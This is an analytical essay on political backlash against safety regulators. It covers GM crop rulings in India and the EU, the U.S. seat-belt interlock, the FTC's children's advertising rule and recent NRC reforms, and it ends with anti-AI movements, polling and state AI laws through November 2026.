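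It would be unfair to say Ramesh ignored the committee. Company-run tests are normal in Europe too, but a committee without its own laboratory could not easily answer doubts about them. The problem was his condition for ending the moratorium, which no finding by the committee could meet. Independent studies had to establish the crop's safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals", and Ramesh did not say who would judge when the public was satisfied.

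In April, a member of parliament asked which law allowed the government to overrule the committee. Ramesh named none in his written answer, in the Lok Sabha's *GM Foods* (2010), and said that the committee itself had referred the decision to the government. In July the ministry changed "Approval" in the committee's name to "Appraisal". Business Standard condemned the change in an editorial, *From approval to appraisal*, for taking away the committee's authority. ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, was more cautious in *India's GEAC renamed as Appraisal Committee* (2010), saying that the committee's powers were now uncertain. The committee had kept working, and in May it had allowed field trials of 17 GM crops, according to BioSpectrum's *GEAC approves 17 Bt crops for trials* (2010).

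*India says no for now to first GM vegetable* reported that Ramesh had presented the moratorium as a chance to set up an independent regulator that could do its own testing. If that had happened, the backlash would have strengthened oversight. The government introduced a bill for a Biotechnology Regulatory Authority in April 2013, but it made the science ministry, which also promoted biotechnology, responsible for the authority. Opponents of GM crops fought the bill, and it lapsed when parliament dissolved in 2014. Critics and supporters of GM crops both said they wanted a better regulator, much as both sides had in the American nuclear dispute, but in India they could not agree on one.

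### Bangladesh's approval

In October 2013, Bangladesh approved local varieties of Bt brinjal that carried the same Mahyco gene. A public research institute had bred them and farmers could save the seed, so the fear of corporate control that had troubled Ramesh had less influence. The agriculture minister strongly supported the crop. In a randomised trial with about 1,200 Bangladeshi farmers, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found that Bt brinjal raised yields by about half and reduced pesticide use.

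That trial did not test long-term effects on health or on wild relatives of the plant, which were among India's main worries. But a country that grows a crop can at least study it, and India's committee later asked Bangladesh for its data, according to Drishti IAS's *GEAC Seeks Information from Bangladesh on Bt Brinjal*.

### What happens to a regulator that others ignore

Companies stop applying when they expect a refusal whatever the evidence. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, and the next year Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. Scott's *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* reported that, according to a study for the Commission, the number of field trials had already fallen by almost 80 per cent since 1998. Expected refusals were not the only cause, because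 shoppers' hostility and attacks on trial plots also discouraged companies.

EFSA has kept more of its expertise than these figures suggest, because import applications give its GM specialists regular work. But it lacks experience of GM crops in European fields. In 2013 farmers grew MON 810 on about 149,000 hectares in five EU countries. In 2024 they grew it on about 70,000 hectares in two, Spain and Portugal, according to the French food safety agency Anses (2025).

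In India, developers have also needed the consent of the state where they want to hold a field trial since 2011, which has made trials harder to conduct. In *Cultivation of Genetically Modified Food Crops* (2012), parliament's agriculture committee called for an end to trials altogether. Meanwhile, farmers planted unapproved seed. A government inquiry estimated that illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton covered about 15 per cent of the cotton area in four states in 2017, and in 2019 officials found Bt brinjal growing in Haryana. Nobody had set conditions for these crops or was monitoring them. A regulator may therefore know less about what is in the fields under a moratorium that farmers can evade than under an approval with conditions.

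Still, bypassing a regulator to refuse a product is usually less dangerous than bypassing it to allow one. A genetically modified aubergine that is never grown can't harm consumers, though farmers may keep spraying ordinary aubergines with insecticide.

### May a government refuse a safe crop?

Many people would object that none of this is a failure, because voters elect governments to make such choices and EFSA assesses only whether a crop is likely to harm health or the environment. People may also care about who owns the seed or what kind of farming their country has, and toxicologists have no special authority on either. The Commission accepted much of this in 2015, when it said that the approval system did not let elected governments act on their concerns. Even Glover told Paquay that it was legitimate for politicians to set evidence aside for political or ethical reasons, as long as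 they were honest about it.

Her condition is the right one. A government that says "EFSA finds this maize safe, and we don't want it" is not bypassing EFSA, just as the FAA is not bypassing the NTSB when it openly declines a recommendation. The older national bans did not meet her condition because they rested on claims of danger that EFSA had rejected. Governments that disliked the legal requirement for scientific grounds could change the law, as they eventually did. But the opt-out does not fully solve the problem, because a minister can cite land use while mainly responding to voters who think the crop is poisonous. In that case, EFSA's finding has still not reached the voters who need it.

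The European Parliament has a different democratic complaint, that the Commission approves GM imports without the support of a majority of governments. Between 2014 and October 2025, it passed 85 non-binding resolutions objecting to GM approvals. Juncker had promised to change the system, but his 2015 proposal would only have let individual countries ban imports, and Parliament rejected it. The complaint has some merit, but the Commission's review found that more governments usually voted for an import than against it.

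### Gene-edited plants

Newer methods such as CRISPR let breeders change chosen parts of a plant's DNA, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law covered the resulting plants, which would have left them in the same deadlock. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) explains that plants that meet set criteria for equivalence to conventional plants will follow a simpler procedure. Other gene-edited plants stay under an adapted version of the GM law. The new rules will apply after a two-year transition.

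This reform reduces both restrictions and checks, because plants in the first category will no longer need a full safety assessment. Lawmakers did not bypass EFSA, which had advised in 2020 that simple edits posed no new kinds of hazard compared with conventional breeding. Anses had disputed the scientific basis of the proposed criteria, and EFSA defended them in 2024. GMWatch's *Review 606*, published by a campaign group in October 2026, calls the change deregulation and describes continuing disputes over it in the EU and Britain. It also notes that the industry has failed to loosen the rules for older kinds of GM crop, so a company with a new Bt maize would still face the votes that blocked 1507.

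## When strict regulation provokes a reaction of its own: cars, advertising and nuclear power

Seed companies have mostly failed to loosen Europe's rules on GM crops. Opponents of strict rules in the United States have often done better, and have sometimes persuaded politicians to restrict the regulator itself as well as loosen its rules. This kind of reaction begins when a public campaign or a zealous regulator produces strict rules. The people who pay for them, or who resent the intrusion, then organise against the regulator.

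### Motives, means and opportunities

The political scientist Eric Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) treats backlash as a reaction to a change in policy, so the term covers attacks on regulators, among other things. In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), he named three conditions for backlash. People need a motive, which is more likely if a policy burdens an organised group, helps people they consider undeserving, or threatens their values. They also need means, such as money and knowledge of how politics works, and an opportunity, above all allies who expect to gain from taking up the complaint.

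His main example is President Obama's health care law of 2010. It penalised people who did not buy insurance, which gave them a motive to oppose it. Doctors and pensioners were already well organised, and Republicans saw a chance to win seats. Republicans gained more than 60 in the House that November, but they never managed to repeal the law.

Patashnik's team also collected about two thousand *New York Times* articles that mentioned backlash. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered almost every area of domestic policy. Some of that spread may have occurred only because journalists used the word more readily. The book's case studies are better evidence, because they include policies that provoked little reaction, such as the bailout of savings banks.

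SoRelle (2025), in a review also titled *Countermobilization*, objects that the definition includes ordinary politics, such as an industry defending its income. She suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. That might suit the study of civil rights, but it would exclude most attacks on safety regulators, and an industry that only wants to recover lost income can harm a regulator just as much as a group reacting to lost status.

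Safety rules are especially vulnerable to backlash. Patashnik (2019) points out in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies for scattered groups such as consumers have few organised defenders, while their opponents are often concentrated. People who benefit from a safety rule are also hard to organise because most of them never learn that it saved them.

### The car that would not start

After Ralph Nader and others publicised the dangers of American cars, Congress made car safety a federal responsibility in 1966. The new regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), soon found that most people ignored their seat belts. In one survey of more than 4,000 drivers, 16 per cent wore a lap belt in large cities and 9 per cent in small ones. NHTSA therefore wanted airbags, which protect people even if they do nothing. The carmakers said airbags were not ready,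 and in 1971 the Nixon White House made the agency delay them.

As a stopgap, the agency required an ignition interlock from August 1973 on new cars without airbags or similar protection, which meant nearly all of them. The engine would start only if the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts.

NHTSA had funded only one trial beforehand, in rental cars, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The interlock did little better than a warning buzzer. Drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with the interlock, about 50 per cent in cars with the buzzer and 23 per cent in ordinary cars. A third of the drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own car. Patashnik advises governments to estimate the likely backlash before they settle a policy's design. NHTSA had such an estimate from the trial but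 went ahead with the interlock anyway.

The interlock raised seat belt use at first. In a NHTSA study in 19 cities, about 67 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer. The gain shrank as owners disconnected the device.

Many owners hated the interlock, and newspapers ran stories about drivers stranded by faulty ones. By 19 October 1973, about two months after the rule took effect, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters and estimated that over 98 per cent were hostile. In 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for a proposal by Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, to forbid the requirement.

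President Ford signed the final law in October 1974, about two weeks after the one that created the NRC. In his White House *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion" but urged Americans to wear their seat belts.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-492* (1974) barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave Congress 60 days to block any rule making airbags compulsory. But the law let NHTSA's staff enter factories, impound crashed cars for up to 72 hours, and demand documents and sworn answers. Manufacturers that called a rule too expensive had to show their figures. The law also doubled the maximum fine to $800,000 and required companies to repair dangerous defects for free.

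The transportation department recommended that President Ford sign the bill. Its lawyers feared that the law would make it easier for manufacturers to delay recalls in court, but they thought the new access to information was worth more, according to the White House file *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974). They were probably right, since the agency lost one kind of rule but got better ways to find dangers.

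The restrictions lasted a long time, however. Congress did not lift the limit on buzzers until 2012, and the U.S. Code still forbids NHTSA to require interlocks. The replacement, a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, made almost no difference in a trial with 818 rental cars in Phoenix. Of the drivers with the reminder, 13.1 per cent wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it. NHTSA did not adopt a rule requiring a front-seat warning that stops only when people buckle up until January 2025.

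The agency also became more cautious. In a 2000 judgment that reviewed the history of airbag rules, the Supreme Court cited resistance to the interlock as a reason the government later let carmakers choose among devices and introduce them gradually.

#### Did Ford kill its own device?

According to Mother Jones (1977), the Ford Motor Company lobbied for the interlock to stop airbags and then lobbied Congress to ban the interlock. The magazine's evidence for the second claim was that some congressional staff said the company had written the amendment.

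*Getting to the First Automatic Occupant Crash Protection Standard*, a history by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, supports only some of this. It confirms that Ford was the only large American carmaker to promote the interlock, and that the industry welcomed the delay to airbags. But General Motors and Chrysler opposed the interlock because they expected it to break down, and Ford itself worried about how the public would react. The history reports finding no direct evidence that the White House had suggested the interlock. Since insurers were campaigning for airbags, their institute had little reason to protect the carmakers.

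Consumers led this attack, and carmakers benefited from it. Wyman used the industry's estimates of what airbags would cost, and the limits on airbag rules had little to do with drivers stuck in car parks. Vogel (1990), in *When Consumers Oppose Consumer Protection*, counts the revolt against the interlock among four successful grass-roots revolts against American safety rules. The others were against motorcycle helmet laws, a ban on the sweetener saccharin, and slow testing of AIDS drugs. In each case the rule stopped people from doing something they wanted to do. They objected to the coercion more than to the safety. A 1978 survey found that Americans preferred, by two to one, automatic protection in new cars to measures that forced them to buckle up.

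### The national nanny

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and dishonest selling. In the late 1960s critics, including Nader's researchers, called it timid, and in 1975 Congress strengthened its power to write rules for whole industries. In 1977 President Carter appointed Michael Pertschuk as its chairman. Pertschuk had helped to write many consumer laws as a Senate aide.

Consumer groups had asked the commission to stop companies from advertising sugary food to children on television, and in 1978 it proposed to go further. Westen, who ran the project, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that the first option was to ban all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. For children of about eight to eleven, it would ban only advertisements for the sugary products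 most likely to rot their teeth.

A *Washington Post* editorial supported the aim of reducing children's sugar consumption, but said that the plan would make the FTC a "great national nanny". People kept using the phrase, and Pertschuk (1981), in *Stoning the National Nanny*, began a lecture on the affair by quoting the editorial. Because the criticism came from a liberal newspaper, the industries under attack could now present their complaint as common sense.

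The commission's legal argument was also weak. Mnookin and Foote (1980) noted that it relied mainly on the claim that the advertising was "unfair", a standard with few precedents, when it could have used the much better established law against deception. They portrayed Pertschuk as a true believer. A federal judge ruled that he had prejudged the question and removed him from the case, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

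Broadcasters, food companies and toy makers could not have done so much damage alone. By 1979 the commission was also investigating or writing rules for funeral directors, insurers, used-car dealers and the bodies that certify products. Few voters would have noticed any one of these businesses' complaints, but Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, describes how they all turned to the same bill, which the commission needed every three years to renew its funding.

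Congress held up the FTC's funding while it argued over the terms, and on 1 May 1980 the agency ran out of money and closed for only a day. The law that followed on 28 May did it far more harm. It stopped the children's advertising rule, narrowed what the commission could do about funerals, insurance and product standards, and let the two houses of Congress veto any new rule. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott later called the ban on reviving the children's advertising proposal "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency".

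Some of these losses were brief. Congress used its veto in 1982 to block a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects, and the Supreme Court ended such vetoes in 1983. But the commission could not base any advertising rule on unfairness until 1994, when Congress wrote a narrower definition into law. The commission still cannot use unfairness to revive its proposal on children's advertising.

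The commission's staff also fell by about half during the 1980s. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* (2021) describes a shift from an activist commission to one that enforced less and wrote fewer rules. The sugar proposal can't be blamed for the whole decline, because President Reagan wanted smaller government everywhere and would probably have cut the FTC anyway.

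Industry led the attack on the FTC from start to finish. The attack weakened the FTC more than the backlash against the interlock weakened NHTSA, because businesses wanted to limit the commission's powers, whereas most angry motorists only wanted to start their cars. NHTSA got new investigative powers in return for what it lost, while the FTC got almost nothing.

### The charge against the nuclear regulator

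The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress had separated from the promoters of nuclear power in 1974, wrote many new requirements after the Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear companies have complained about the cost ever since. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for reviewing their plans, so a slow review both raises their fees and delays their projects. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design application.

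The evidence that regulation made reactors expensive is mixed. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to NRC regulation. But between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed 14 large reactors and companies finished only two, so a licence was not enough to make the other twelve worth building.

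For decades the industry had a motive and the means to attack the NRC but little opportunity, because few utilities wanted new reactors. That changed when concern about the climate led many Democrats to support nuclear power and demand for electricity began to rise. In June 2024 the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act 88 to 2, and President Biden signed it in July. The Act cut fees for developers of advanced reactors, set deadlines for some reviews and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists. It also required the commission to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, which led to the wording about "enabling" the technology.

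President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, in which he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard for the cost. He gave the commission 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 to decide whether an old one could keep running. He also ordered it to revise all its rules, reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, reorganise and cut staff.

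Three weeks later, on 13 June, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said that Trump had cited no such cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson was a Democrat but did not oppose nuclear power. He had worked in the energy department's nuclear office, and Trump had first appointed him in 2020.

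Others left voluntarily. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the NRC, which had about 2,800 employees, had lost nearly 200 since January, and that acting officials held almost half of its senior posts.

### New rules and faster licences

The order called for proposals for revised rules by February 2026 and final rules by November, but the NRC did not propose its broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight until 11 September, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

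The first major reactor rule finalised under the order, in October, lets companies support a licence application with tests and analyses from reactors that the energy or defence departments have already authorised. E&E News had reported in July 2025 that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" such reactors. The rule does not go that far. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how the commercial plant would differ from the test reactor in design, site or hazards, according to an NRC statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, notes that lawmakers and other organisations had raised concerns. The rule's effect will depend largely on how hard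 the NRC's reviewers question another department's work.

In November the NRC cut back the duties of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that doubted the Detroit reactor in 1956. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). According to Gayed's investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), the committee will no longer have to review licence renewals, and 85 renewals could move faster. The public can comment until 17 December.

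Licensing has sped up. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled, and the commission issued a construction permit in March 2026. But the order can't be the only cause. When Trump signed it, the review had been under way for a year, and the NRC had nearly finished approving a new NuScale design ahead of schedule.

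### Overdue reform or lost independence?

Supporters of the changes argue that a regulator can do harm by being too careful. If a slow review keeps a coal plant open for another five years, the smoke may kill more people than the reactor ever would. Everyone would have blamed the NRC for an accident, but it seldom had to answer for deaths from coal smoke. They think Congress and the president have corrected this old bias. The near-unanimous Senate vote also suggests that the complaint was not just an industry's excuse.

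Critics reply that the president has taken control of decisions that Congress gave to an independent commission. Under another of Trump's orders, the White House reviews the NRC's important rules before they are published. A commissioner who has seen a colleague fired without being accused of any fault may hesitate to vote against a licence. The deadlines add to the pressure, especially while experienced staff are leaving.

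These arguments are mostly about different things, so both can be right. There is a strong case for lower fees, more specialists and reasonable deadlines, and the ADVANCE Act provided all three without touching the commissioners' independence. That case doesn't justify dismissing Hanson, because reviews were already getting faster while he served. The reduced role for outside advisers is harder to judge. Their time may be better spent on new designs than on routine renewals, but the AEC also thought it could safely overrule its advisers when it was in a hurry.

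The NRC can still refuse a licence or shut down a reactor, and no accident has shown its inspectors to be less effective. But its expertise and independence are weaker than they were in 2024, and the planned cuts in inspection hours could make the agency slower to notice the decline in safety that critics warn of.

### Does a change of government make the difference?

In these cases, a regulator's reputation for serving a technology's opponents mattered less than one might expect, although such a reputation does make it a target when the technology's supporters take power. This pattern fits Pertschuk's FTC best. Nobody seriously thought that NHTSA wanted to abolish cars. Some supporters of nuclear power did distrust the NRC under Gregory Jaczko, its chairman from 2009 to 2012. He had worked for two of the industry's critics in Congress and later called for an end to nuclear power. But for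 most of the NRC's history, antinuclear groups have accused it of serving the industry.

Opponents of these regulators could succeed without their own party in power. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress in 1974 and 1980, and Carter signed the law that restricted the commission his own appointee led. A Democratic president also signed the ADVANCE Act. Even a regulator's usual supporters could turn against it when a rule was costly or irritating enough to an organised or very large group.

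A later change of president affected the agencies more than Congress did. Congress had limited the FTC's legal powers and the NRC's freedom to take its time, but the heaviest staff losses came under Reagan and Trump, who both wanted smaller or more obedient agencies for reasons that went well beyond one technology. These three American cases were all chosen because the regulator came under attack, so they can't show how often strict rules lead to an attack.

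None of the three regulators was abolished. Nuclear companies still need a regulator the public trusts, as they did in 1974, so dismissing Hanson could hurt the developers it was supposed to help.

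## What anti-AI movements demand and what they have won

American AI companies have few strict rules to resent so far, though some of their investors already spend heavily to prevent more. Most public anger is directed at the companies and their buildings. By November 2026, that anger was influencing campaigns for governor and Congress, so it had clearly become a backlash.

### Who is in the movement

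"Anti-AI movement" is a loose label for groups that overlap but want different things. The most visible are people who live near planned data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on. They object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and generous tax breaks. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, says rural Texans saw the state subsidise data centres while their schools closed. Conserve Ohio, which campaigns for local limits, has supporters in both parties.

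Workers and artists mostly want control over how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use it. The Teamsters union wants laws that require a human driver in self-driving lorries. Separately, several families sued Character.AI and OpenAI after the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and some of the parents testified to the Senate in September 2025.

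Another group fears that AI could escape human control. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to stop training the most powerful models until somebody can show how to make them safe.

Populists on the left and right have joined all these causes. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national halt to data-centre construction, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, attacks AI companies from the right. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) defines AI populism as the view that AI is an elite political project to be resisted, a view that makes a chatbot's usefulness largely irrelevant.

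Many people in these movements would reject the name "anti-AI". PauseAI tells newcomers that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and the actors' union bargains over consent and pay, not over whether AI should exist. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, said she regularly uses AI to write assignments but wants the government to regulate it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). She may be fairly typical. In September 2026, most Americans said they used AI at least once a day, even though opinion of it had fallen sharply since December (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

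### What the pollsters asked

In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow". Among Republicans, 54 per cent chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, nearly as many said so about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. People could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up to keep AI under control.

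In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 86 per cent of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is better evidence of support, though respondents didn't have to say how long a delay they would accept. In the same survey, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

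For several years, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked in the same words whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. A year earlier the figures were 50 and 10 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares five surveys and reaches the conclusion in its title.

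Opposition to data centres seems to have grown much faster than general unease. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens and found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. In September, Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21 per cent were in favour. Some of that increase probably comes from the wording, because 30 per cent of Annenberg's respondents were neutral, while only 7 per cent of Quinnipiac's were neither opposed nor in favour. But Boudreau also found a jump in local opposition since December.

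Some opposition to data centers may be negotiable. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoria weakened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

### A low priority for most voters

AI's rank among voters' priorities depends on how many issues a pollster lets people choose. In an October AP-NORC survey, 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 64 per cent for the war with Iran. Gallup found that 30 per cent of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. In Boudreau's September survey, 16 per cent named AI as a policy priority, more than double the December figure.

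The share falls further when people can pick only two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 per cent put AI in their top two issues. Respondents may not really believe their answer about extinction, or they may think that no politician can do anything about it. Either way, the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll does not show that a huge bloc of voters is demanding action.

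Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional aides, found that 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues that November. The aides were roughly right about the issue's low national ranking but could easily have underestimated its effect. In a local vote on a data centre, someone who cares more about grocery prices can still vote against it.

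### Five kinds of demand

Anti-AI movements make five kinds of demands: to stop or pause AI, keep data centres out of particular places, protect jobs and tax the gains, hold companies responsible for harm (especially to children), and test or license advanced models. Pollsters, campaigners and legislators have each focused on different demands.

Calls to stop or pause AI development have produced famous petitions but no American law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and some of the field's founding scientists signed it. Ortutay and Sanders note that by autumn 2026 some heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown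 because he feared China would gain an advantage.

The location of data centres gets by far the most attention at the ballot box. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A town can block a building through zoning but has no practical way to prevent a company from training a model elsewhere. This may partly explain why some people whose main worry is AI itself are enthusiastic about local bans.

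Jobs are the main concern in polls about everyday life. Annenberg found that 41 per cent of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Legislators have done little in response. Efforts to tax those who profit from AI have had little success either. California's Proposition 40, a 5 per cent tax on fortunes above $1 billion, was heading for defeat the morning after the November vote. The tax was not specifically about AI, but the state's technology leaders helped pay for the campaign against it.

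Liability and child protection attract politicians of both parties because the victims are easy to sympathise with. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, compares the politics to the campaign against tobacco companies in the 1990s. In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured users sue.

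Testing or licensing advanced models has broad support, but few people demonstrate for it. The most ambitious American proposal was a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would have made developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before releasing them. Quinnipiac's 86 per cent suggests that most people would approve of something like this, yet none of the 41 local measures in November dealt with it. Of the five demands, this one would do most to build a safety regulator's oversight capacity.

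### What they have won

The table covers the movements' main wins in the United States up to early December 2026. A win counts as adding oversight capacity only if it makes some public body better able to find or stop danger from AI.

| Win | Who pushed for it | Oversight capacity | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | State officials of both parties, child-safety and AI safety groups, musicians, populists | Unchanged, but states stayed free to add it | Unchanged, but existing state rules survived |
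| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State senator Scott Wiener and AI safety groups, with Anthropic's endorsement | Added: the state receives reports of serious incidents, and whistleblowers get protection | Barely changed: no model needs permission |
| California's SB 243, October 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla and bereaved parents | Slightly added: yearly reports to a state office from 2027 | Added: rules for companion chatbots |
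| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Assemblyman Alex Bores, state senator Andrew Gounardes and AI safety groups | Added: incident reports and a new state office | Barely changed after the governor's amendments |
| Local data-centre bans and limits, November 2026 | Residents' groups such as Conserve Ohio | Unchanged | Added for buildings, not for models |
| Election of critics as governors and members of Congress, November 2026 | Mostly Democratic candidates and party groups | None yet | None yet |

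The federal ban would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed it inside a large budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors did not want to lose power to Washington, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. When Republican leaders revived the proposal that autumn, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, argued for states' rights. Congress did not pass it, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

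SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot inspect a company or test a model itself. The law gave California access to information but little expertise to use it, since the emergency services office was not set up to employ AI specialists. Wiener's more ambitious 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have exposed developers to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

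New York's law shows that a bill can become less restrictive while adding capacity for oversight. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to remove that prohibition and model the bill on California's law. The agreement also added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and report on them every year. The developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. These duties begin in January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the office will have enough staff to understand the reports it receives.

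Small groups that specialise in AI safety and a few technically minded legislators were mostly responsible for these two laws, so calling the laws victories for an anti-AI movement gives the crowds too much credit. Bores, for example, has a degree in computer science and used to work for a software company. Public suspicion of AI probably helped by making a vote for safety rules popular, but few of the people who fill planning meetings about data centres were asking for incident reports.

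### The November 2026 elections

Voters approved 40 of the 41 local measures, according to *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026). Some measures blocked existing projects, and others applied to any future project. Ruddock reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages that worked with Conserve Ohio to amend their charters approved the amendments, several by more than 70 per cent.

Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that all three winners had promised moratoria on new data centres. The Texas result could matter most, because the state accounts for 41 per cent of the computing capacity that companies plan to add in the United States in 2028, according to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, wants a moratorium until the legislature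 deals with the effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislature's next session runs until the middle of 2027. But most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently, and none of the three winners takes office before January.

Georgia voters also elected a third Democrat to the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity companies. The win gave Democrats control of the commission for the first time since 1996. The commission can influence who pays for data centres' power, but it has no role in checking whether the AI models they run are safe.

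The congressional results may matter more for AI rules than the moratoria. Democratic groups ran advertisements against House Republicans who had voted for the 2025 ban on state laws, and challengers beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Curi also counts Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota among the AI safety advocates who won or were about to win. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent millions of dollars through its network and achieved little.

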